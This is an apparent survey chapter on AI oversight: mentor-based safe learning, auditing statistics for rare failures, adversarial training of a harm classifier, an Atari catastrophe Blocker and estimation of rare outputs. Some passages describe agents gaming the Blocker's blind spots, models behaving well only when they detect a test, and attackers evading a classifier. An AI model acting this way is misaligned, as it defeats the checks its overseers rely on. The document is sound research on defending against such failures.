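Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the advance estimates of danger and give the agent a *mentor*, an expert who shows what they would do. Each round works like this:

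1. The agent observes a case $x_t$.
2. It chooses an action or asks the mentor.
3. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in this case, and the agent does that.
4. The agent's action $y_t$ has a payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ between 0 and 1. This is the chance that it causes no catastrophe in this round, given that none has happened before.

The agent never observes the payoffs, just as people in real life can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Everything the agent learns about danger therefore comes from the mentor's actions.

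The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in case $x$, the regret is

$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$.

If the mentor would have had a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.049. This standard is demanding because the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances in each round. A risk of one in a million per round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds. For a 99% chance, the risk per round has to be about one in 100 million.

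Ordinary theory requires average regret to shrink as T grows, but here total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks must both shrink towards zero. A longer run can carry a lower total risk because the developer chooses T in advance and makes the agent more cautious for longer runs.

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues represent each case as a point with $n$ coordinates, such as a document's age, length and amount of handwriting. They then assume *local generalisation*:

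$|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))| \le L \, \|x - x'\|$.

This limits the added risk of copying what the mentor did in a similar case $x'$, instead of doing what the mentor would do in $x$, to $L$ times the distance between the cases. For example, if $L$ is 1 and the mentor threw away a sheet of paper in a case 0.001 away, throwing away the new sheet adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

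Local generalisation can hold only if the coordinates separate cases that need different treatment, which a sheet's weight alone wouldn't do.

### Why a few questions can fail

Even with local generalisation, Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm is safe in general if the share of rounds with a question falls to zero. Some environment will drive it to almost certain catastrophe, although the mentor would never cause one. Their proof constructs such an environment, with two actions and with cases spread evenly between 0 and 1:

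1. Divide the line into $f$ equal sections, and toss a coin for each to decide which action is safe there.
2. Give the safe action a payoff of 1. Give the unsafe action a payoff of 1 at the ends of the section, falling to $1 - L/(2f)$ in the middle. The slope never exceeds $L$, so local generalisation holds.
3. An answer in one section reveals nothing about any other. An algorithm that asks $g$ questions therefore leaves at least $f - g$ sections unexplored, and in those it can only guess.
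4. Set $f = \sqrt{gT}$. If $g$ is a tiny share of $T$, then $f$ is much larger than $g$, so most sections remain unexplored. It is also much smaller than $T$, so the agent meets each section many times.

Take 100 questions in a million rounds, with $L$ equal to 1. There are 10,000 sections, and at least 9,900 of them never get a question. About half the cases fall in the middle half of a section, where the unsafe action carries a risk of at least one in 40,000. The agent picks the unsafe action in roughly half of those, so it takes a risk of this size about 250,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about $e^{-6.25}$, or 0.2%. In general the chance is roughly

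$\exp\left(-\dfrac{L}{16}\sqrt{\dfrac{T}{g}}\right)$

or less, which goes to zero whenever $g$ grows more slowly than $T$.

The sections have to be narrow enough that most of them get no questions, but wide enough that the risks from mistakes add up. With a million sections, each mistake would carry a risk of at most one in two million, so even a mistake in every round would leave a 61% chance of survival.

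The result holds even if the algorithm knows $L$ and every case in advance. The algorithm fails because the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern that carries over from one section to the next.

### An algorithm for mentors who follow a pattern

A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. Theorists have two standard measures of richness.

The *VC dimension* of a class of policies is the largest number of cases that the policies can sort in every possible way. For example, one class contains the rules that throw away every receipt dated before some cutoff. These rules can sort a single receipt either way, but none of them keeps an older receipt and throws away a newer one, so the VC dimension is 1.

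The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing each case in response to the learner's earlier answers. For 1,000 receipts it is 9, because a learner that gives the answer that most of the remaining cutoffs imply eliminates at least half of them with every mistake. If a date can be any point on a continuous line, the opponent can always choose the middle of the remaining stretch, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite even though the VC dimension is still 1.

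The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues requires the class to have either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. With a finite Littlestone dimension, an opponent can choose the cases freely. With only a finite VC dimension, the cases must be spread out enough that no region is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under an even spread, where σ is a fixed number. Neither dimension is finite for the class in the impossibility proof, because it includes every pattern of coin tosses and the number of tosses grows without limit.

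The algorithm combines Hedge, which shifts weight towards candidate policies that do well, with a rule for unfamiliar cases. A number ε sets how cautious it is. In each round it works roughly as follows:

1. With probability $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, let Hedge pick a policy, which proposes an action.
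3. Look through the unfamiliar cases that the mentor has already answered, and find the closest one in which the mentor took that action. If it is further away than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, ask the mentor.
4. If it is close enough, take the proposed action.

The random questions in step 1 limit the number of mistakes to about $T\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent can still be wrong about familiar cases, but the distance check limits the added risk from each mistake to $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$, because the mentor took the same action in a similar case. The total added risk is therefore about $L\,T\varepsilon^{1+1/n}$.

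Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are then

$\text{regret} \approx T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and $\text{questions} \approx T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

The table shows what they imply for different numbers of coordinates.

| Coordinates (n) | Regret after a million rounds | Questions in a million rounds | Rounds needed for a regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
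| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 10²² |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 10⁴² |

With ten coordinates, the agent asks in 72% of rounds, yet its chance of avoiding catastrophe could still be 52 percentage points below the mentor's. These figures omit factors that weaken the bounds. The regret bound includes a factor of the logarithm of T, the number of rounds, which is about 14 for a million rounds. Even with one coordinate and every constant equal to 1, the bound would be 0.14.

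### What safety costs in questions

For a fixed number of rounds, the developer can choose ε to balance the number of questions against safety. The next table shows this tradeoff for a million rounds and one coordinate between 0 and 1, again omitting constants and logarithms.

| ε | Random questions | Questions about unfamiliar cases | Bound on the added chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
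| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | 320,000 | 100,000 | 0.0001 |

Reducing random questions from 10% of rounds to 3% removes the guarantee, because the bound rises to 1 and rules out nothing. Increasing them from 10% to 32% makes the guarantee 100 times stronger. The number of labels matters far more here, where mistakes are irreparable, than in ordinary label-efficient learning, where cutting the labels by two thirds raises the bound on average loss by a factor of less than two.

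With ten coordinates, no setting of ε brings the bound below about 0.25 unless the agent asks in every round, because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of possible cases. A million answers spread evenly over ten dimensions form a grid with only about four points along each dimension, spaced a quarter of the range apart. Descriptions of documents or images usually have far more than ten coordinates, unless a neural network can compress them into a few that still capture every difference that matters for safety.

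These bounds are upper limits, so a better algorithm might need fewer questions. But it would have to use more than the answers from nearby cases, because any method that relies only on those has to cover the same space with questions.

### Actions with lasting consequences

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of cases, and only a catastrophe counts against the agent later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments in which each action affects what happens next. The agent is never reset, and it has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster.

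The comparison now involves two separate runs from the same starting point. If $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's states and actions, $s_t^m$ are the states the mentor would reach and $r$ is the reward, the regret is

$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t^m, m(s_t^m)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$.

If the mentor reaches a state that earns 1 per round forever and the agent falls into a trap that earns 0, the regret is close to T.

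The proof splits this gap in two, using what the mentor's actions would have earned in the states the agent reached. The first part is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor, and the second is the loss from taking worse actions in those states. For example, if a robot has flooded the office but now mops it as well as the mentor would, its whole loss is in the first part.

That part is hard to bound, because one slip can lead to a bad state much later. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The earlier guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues use this to choose payoffs that capture the environment's transition probabilities, and show that the regret for the whole run is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe. If the regret for avoiding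 catastrophe shrinks towards zero, so does the average loss of reward per round.

The final bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million rounds, that is about 32,000 with one coordinate and 530,000 with ten, so the average loss per round is at most about 3% of the maximum reward in the first case and 53% in the second.

The 2025 method also needs fewer questions to avoid catastrophe, because it makes better use of the assumption that one candidate policy always matches the mentor. According to its formulas, a bound of 0.01 for a million rounds and one coordinate takes about 20,000 questions instead of 110,000. With ten coordinates, the bound still can't go below about 0.25 without constant questions, because the answers have to cover the same space.

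Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It takes too much computation, and it assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. It also needs a perfect measure of the distance between states, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one. They suggest that training data collected before deployment could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

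### Acting only when the hypotheses agree

Other researchers replace the distance measure with a list of hypotheses. In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh proposed "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know". It receives the correct answer whenever it outputs "I don't know", but it may do so only a limited number of times.

With a finite list of hypotheses and reliable answers, the learner can act only when all the hypotheses that still fit the data agree, and ask a question when they disagree. Each answer then eliminates at least one hypothesis, so N hypotheses require at most N − 1 questions. With 1,000 receipts, there are 1,001 possible cutoffs. If the receipts arrive in date order, each "throw away" answer may eliminate only one cutoff, so the learner could need 1,000 questions. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes would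 make at most nine on the same receipts.

Kosoy applies a similar test in environments with traps. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent works like this:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while.
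2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the advisor act.
3. It updates the probabilities after each step and drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

Since the advisor never enters traps, any action it might take is safe, as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. The agent can become much better than its advisor because it learns which of the safe actions is best. By contrast, the algorithms with a mentor guarantee only performance close to the mentor's.

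The bounds depend on how far ahead the agent plans and on the number of hypotheses, N. For a horizon of H steps, the bound on the average loss scales as $N^{1.5}H^{-1/4}$ and the bound on the number of questions as $N^{1.5}H^{1/4}$, with other factors multiplying both. At a horizon of a million steps, the H terms alone give a loss of about 3% and 32 questions. With only ten hypotheses, $N^{1.5}$ is about 32, which raises the bound on the loss to 100% and makes the guarantee empty at that horizon.

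### Preparing for the worst plausible world

A short list of hypotheses may leave out the truth. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that can consider an infinite set of models, such as every model a computer program could express. The agent updates each model's probability by Bayes' rule. To choose an action, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts for it.

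Suppose the cleaning robot can shred a box of old papers or store it. Its three leading models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08. Shredding is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the three models, and storing is worth 0.6 in all of them. With β at 0.5, the robot considers only the first model and shreds the box. With β at 0.95, it has to consider all three. The worst-case value of shredding is then 0.1, so the robot stores the box.

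Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. In each round, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the sampled mentor would do better in the sampled world than the agent's own cautious plan by a random margin. It also defers to the mentor whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of deferring falls to zero.

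Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before and that a computer could recognise within certain limits of time and memory. With probability at least

$1 - \dfrac{1-\beta}{c_E \, w(\mu)}$,

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor might. Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world.

The proof pairs the true model with a copy that is identical until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero. Before $E$ happens, both models fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, $c_E$. If β is high enough, the copy remains among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

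This works even if the designers can't define $E$, an advantage that none of the other approaches offers so directly. But β still has to be high enough for $E$. If the true model starts with a probability of 1% and $c_E$ is 0.1%, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. It would help to have the mentor take every action for a long initial period, because the true model would gain probability before the agent acted alone.

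The agent also does not simply imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin in each round, and heads earns 1 while tails earns one half. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Although the mentor might have taken any one of these actions, the agent repeats the better one more often. That is an improvement here, but it could be harmful if the damage came from doing the same thing too often.

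Cohen and Hutter also don't show how many questions the agent must ask before their long-run results hold. The calculations are infeasible unless the set of models is very simple.

Cohen and Hutter later worked with Neel Nanda on an agent that only imitates an expert. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), the agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the expert assigns to it, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. If one model assigns 0.9 to "shred" and 0.1 to "keep", and another assigns 0.2 and 0.8, the agent shreds with probability 0.2, keeps with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7. It asks less often as the models converge.

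In a toy experiment, an expert sends restaurant requests for three fussy clients of a travel agency. The imitator considered about half a million models of the expert. It asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, or 1.5%, and no client ever left. The models included the true expert, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when none of them is right.

### Which assumptions can hold

Each approach avoids catastrophe by assuming something that a developer would have to supply.

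| Approach | What the agent needs at the start | What the person must do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knows what it knows" | A list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Answer correctly | Up to one question for almost every hypothesis |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | A finite list that includes the true environment and advisor | Avoid traps and sometimes take the best action | Bounds that grow quickly with the list |
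| Pessimistic Bayesian agent | Some initial probability for the true model | Never cause the catastrophe | Infeasible calculations and no time limit |
| Mentor with local generalisation | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a reliable measure of similarity | Act safely | Questions that cover every dimension |

The hypothesis-based methods can fail without warning if the true hypothesis is not on their list. Suppose the cleaning robot has only two hypotheses, that contracts have blue covers and that contracts are always in folders. Both imply that a loose white contract is scrap, so the robot shreds it without asking. A longer list makes such gaps less likely but needs more questions or more computing.

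A method based on distance would ask about the white contract if the contract were far from every sheet the mentor had thrown away. But if the distance measure ignores signatures, the contract counts as close to ordinary paper and the robot again asks nothing. Whether the developer supplies a distance measure or a complete list of possible worlds, it has to separate contracts from scrap before the robot meets its first white contract. This is probably easier with a distance measure, since pretraining already teaches networks many such differences.

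Oversight can fail because of the person as well as the model. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. This is consistent with the Claude Code experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands. It is a reason for a system to ask "what would you do?" instead of "may I do this?" However, demonstrating the right action takes more of the mentor's time than approving one, and it helps only if the mentor can do the task.

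All the guarantees that involve a mentor are also relative to that mentor's performance. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use the system at all. A mentor whose actions carry a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per round has a 63% chance of causing one within a million rounds. An agent with a regret of 0.01 could then have a 64% chance of causing one and still meet its guarantee.

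## Estimating failure rates from a small audited sample

A guarantee that an agent will be almost as safe as its mentor is of little use unless people know how safe the mentor is. Likewise, an automatic reviewer is worth relying on only if it misses few harmful actions. People have to estimate both failure rates from the small share of cases they can check, or *audit*.

### What a clean audit rules out

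Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of its decisions, and people audit $n$ of them at random. The chance that they find no failures is

$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$,

which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. After $n$ clean checks, people can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

If an audit of 10,000 decisions finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. A system that made a million decisions could still have about 300 failures, and one that made a billion, as Anthropic's agents did in August 2026, could have about 300,000.

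The limit on the number of failures depends on the share of decisions that people check. If they check a share $\varepsilon$, the chance that they check none of $k$ bad decisions is $(1-\varepsilon)^k$.

| Share of decisions checked | Chance of catching a single bad decision | Bad decisions needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 29 |
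| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 95% | 95% | 1 |

The need to limit the total number of possible failures restricts how sparse feedback can become. When people use random checks to train a system, they can review a smaller share of its decisions as it does more work. But to claim that there were fewer than 300 failures in total, they must keep checking 1% of all decisions, and they must check 95% to rule out even one failure.

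Small failure rates also take a lot of labour to confirm. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a carmaker for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its car is worth releasing only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and by the rule of three, showing this would take 300 million miles without a crash. For an agent with a target of one failure in a million decisions, people would have to check three million decisions without finding a failure, which would take 500,000 hours at ten minutes per check.

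If the audit finds failures, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$ for one failure and $6.3/n$ for two. Small counts leave a wide range of plausible failure rates. For example, Anthropic's auto mode missed about nine of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, so its true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%.

The rule assumes that auditors sample decisions one at a time. Suppose they instead read 100 whole sessions of 100 decisions each. If failures tend to fill entire sessions, the 10,000 decisions provide little more evidence than 100 independent checks, and the limit is closer to 3% than 0.03%. The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles.

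### Adding the cases nobody audited

Often a model has labelled every case, and people have audited a few. Counting the model's labels uses all the data but includes the model's errors. Counting only the audited cases avoids those errors but leaves a wide margin. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Their estimate of an average, which adapts a method from survey statistics, is

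$\hat\theta = \dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) + \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[y_j - f(x_j)\right]$,

where $f$ is the model's label, $y$ is the human label, the first sum covers the $N$ unaudited cases and the second covers the $n$ audited ones. The second term measures how far the model's labels are off on average and corrects for it.

Suppose a model flags 2% of a million decisions as failures. People audit 1,000 random decisions and find that the model missed ten failures and wrongly flagged four harmless decisions. The correction is (10 − 4)/1,000, or 0.6 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 2.6%. The 95% margin of error is

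$1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$,

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its labels. Here the margin is about 0.7 points. If 20 of the audited decisions were flagged, people found 26 failures in all, and the audited cases alone would also give 2.6%, but with a margin of 1.0 points. Narrowing that to 0.7 by auditing more would take about 800 more audits.

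The margin shrinks because the audit now has to measure only the model's errors, and there are 14 of those in the sample compared with 26 failures. A poor model can make the margin wider. If this one had flagged 2% of decisions at random, the margin would have been 1.3 points, worse than ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight λ wherever they appear in the formula. The method is the original one when λ is 1 and ignores the model when λ is 0. With far more unaudited cases than audited ones, the best weight makes $n$ audits worth

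$\dfrac{n}{1-\rho^2}$

audits without a model, where ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the example ρ is about 0.7, so 1,000 audits do the work of about 1,900. A correlation of 0.9 would make them worth about 5,300, and a correlation of 0.3 only 1,100.

Researchers now use this method to evaluate language models. An automatic metric scores every output, people score a few, and the correction removes the metric's average bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) compares metrics by how many human labels they save.

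The margin of error is valid only if the model didn't learn from the audited cases, since it would make fewer errors on those than on the rest. This is a problem when labels are so scarce that the same ones must both train and check the model. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) divides the labels into parts and trains several models, each on all parts but one. The part left out then provides the correction for that model. This gave narrower margins than setting aside some labels for training and using the rest for the audit.

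The formula is also misleading when errors are rare. If the 1,000 audits had found no errors by the model, the estimated variance of the errors would be zero, and the margin would shrink to 0.03 points. But by the rule of three, the model could still have missed failures in 0.3% of decisions, or 3,000 in a million. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on this large-sample approximation, and anyone auditing for rare harm would need them.

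### Auditing suspicious cases more often

Auditors can also use the model's labels to decide where to look. A standard correction removes the resulting bias if the selection is random with known probabilities. If case $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of being in the audit, each failure that people find counts as $1/\pi_i$ failures:

$\hat{p} = \dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{audit}} \dfrac{y_i}{\pi_i}$.

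This estimate is right on average if every case that could be a failure has some chance $\pi_i$ of being audited. Uesato and colleagues show that it is most precise when $\pi_i$ is proportional to the square root of the predicted chance of failure. Each case adds roughly its chance of failure divided by $\pi_i$ to the variance, and the square-root rule minimizes the total for a fixed number of audits.

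In the example, about 80% of the flagged decisions are failures, compared with 1% of the others. The rule makes a flagged decision about nine times as likely to be audited, so the 2% of decisions that are flagged receive about 150 of the 1,000 audits. The margin stays at about 0.7 points because 10,000 of the 26,000 failures are scattered among the 980,000 decisions that the model didn't flag.

The method saves much more when failures are rare and the predictions are good. Uesato and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks, driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid robot on its feet. They counted the episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. For the car, weighted sampling needed 750 episodes and random sampling needed 11,000. For the robot, weighted sampling needed 15,000 and random sampling needed 510,000.

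Weighted audits are much less useful for ruling failures out. Suppose there are 100 failures in a million decisions, and a score puts 99 of them in the most suspicious 1%. A random audit of 1,000 decisions has only a 10% chance of finding any. If people take half their audits from the suspicious group, they should find about five. But the 500 audits of the other 990,000 decisions will almost certainly be clean, and 500 clean checks are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, or about 5,900 failures. To show that most of the failures are in the suspicious group, the auditors would need to randomly check many more of the decisions that the score rates as safe.

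### Searching for failures

Some failures are so rare that random testing may not find even one. The typical humanoid agent in the 2018 experiments fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Testers would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, so if they ran only as many episodes as the agent was trained on, they might see none and conclude that it never falls.

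Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict which starting conditions would lead to failure. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough training data, so they used records of earlier versions, which failed more often. The search draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor | Time at random | Time with the predictor |
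|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

These figures are for the median of five agents, and the times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. The predictions also helped to choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen using weighted testing was more than three times as robust as the one chosen using random testing.

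The search depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If the agent has learned to avoid every old mistake but has acquired a new one, the predictor may steer the search away from the new mistake. Finding a failure proves there is a problem, but finding none does not give an upper bound on the failure rate, as the rule of three does for random tests, because nobody knows what share of the possible failures the search could have reached. The simulator recognised falls and crashes automatically. If a person has to judge each test instead, the search also saves human labour, but only for failures that the person can recognise.

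### Training against an attacker

Once testers can find failures, developers can train on them and search again. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this on a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which someone was injured. They had in mind a situation where people can examine tens of thousands of outputs in training but not hundreds of millions in use.

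Contractors attacked the classifier by describing injuries in text that it scored as safe. The researchers added these examples and automatic paraphrases of them to the training data. They then gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The table shows the average time a contractor took to find one failure.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
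|---|---|---|
| Before training on attacks | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After training on attacks | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

An ordinary random test showed no improvement. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and each of the four versions of the classifier missed two or three of them. For a classifier that missed two, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.26%. Showing that one version missed half as many injuries as another would take roughly 30,000 snippets with injuries. Because injuries were uncommon, finding that many would take more than a million labels.

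Time to failure is therefore a useful measure when random audits can't separate two systems. But it depends on how hard failures are for particular attackers to find, and the contractors often submitted borderline cases. Members of the research team used the same tool with different strategies and found failures with more direct injuries. Attackers also still succeeded every 26 minutes, so the system was far from guaranteed to be safe, even though the classifier could reject a quarter of harmless text without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories.

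### Teaching a program to block catastrophes

All these tests let the system fail, which is acceptable only in a simulator or when somebody can stop the output before it does harm. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues asked how much human labour it would take to train an agent without a single catastrophe. A person watched an Atari agent, blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect, and substituted a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions, called the *Blocker*, took over permanently.

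The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and as shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. Agents with oversight learned both games without a catastrophe, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek catastrophes.

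Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which lets an agent replay the level and collect more points. An early Blocker worked well for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait in the top right corner to be killed, where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The final rate was one death in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without oversight.

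Pong agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but were not blocked from causing one, never stopped causing them. As they kept learning, they periodically forgot what the penalties had taught them. Developers who rely on a Blocker therefore have to leave it in place permanently.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

$C = t \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$,

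where $t$ is the time per label, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ now stands for the number of observations a person must watch for each catastrophe among them. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have raised the cost to 110 days of uninterrupted watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might take 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, the researchers estimate at least a year.

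The safer an agent is, the more human time it takes to collect examples of its remaining catastrophes. Testing the Blocker has the same problem. If it caught all 120 catastrophes in a fresh test, its miss rate could still be 2.5%. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would require it to catch 3,000 in a row. A person would have to watch for about 110 hours to see that many at the early rate, and for more than seven years at the later one. Provoking catastrophes in a simulator would take far less time, but the result would apply only to the kinds of catastrophe that the testers provoked.

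### Estimating risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. It is mainly concerned about models that behave well on any input they classify as a test. Such a model would occasionally misclassify a test as real use, perhaps too rarely for any tester to observe. Estimating the small probability of a catastrophe could still distinguish this model from a harmless one.

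ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes looking for structure inside the network. Suppose a network acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which can be calculated without ever observing the event. This estimate depends on the independence assumption, and if the 20 features always occur together, the true probability is one in 100.

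Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on language models with one to four layers. They picked single words or word fragments that a model would produce on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They ran each model about four billion times on each kind of input to learn the true probabilities, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

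One group of methods searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then reweights the results as in a weighted audit. The other group extrapolates from the network's internal activations. One such method splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 recordings into four billion artificial ones. Both groups did better than random sampling, and searching for inputs did best.

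However, input search can fail dangerously. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that for the rarest outputs it often finds no example and returns an estimate of zero. Their own method works on activations and divides the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, it can split a one-in-a-million event into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten and easy to sample. Its estimates tended to be better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

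These methods can't yet certify anything about a deployed model. ARC acknowledges that its approach had not beaten input search and that it doesn't know how to build the catastrophe detector the approach requires. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* has since reported estimates much better than random sampling, but for wide networks with random, untrained parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* says that merely matching random sampling on a trained network with only 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

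### From a small test to full deployment

Another way to deal with rare failures is to measure near misses. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000 and complies once, a single test of that request will almost certainly show a refusal, but the probability of compliance is still informative. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this probability for each query in a small test and use the highest values to predict how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger deployment.

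Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$,

$-\log Q(n)$

falls by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. It estimates this factor from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of that chance falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer, one query in 10,000 will have at least a 0.2% chance of a harmful answer, and one in 100,000 at least a 1.7% chance. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

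Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings for this kind of forecast. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones.

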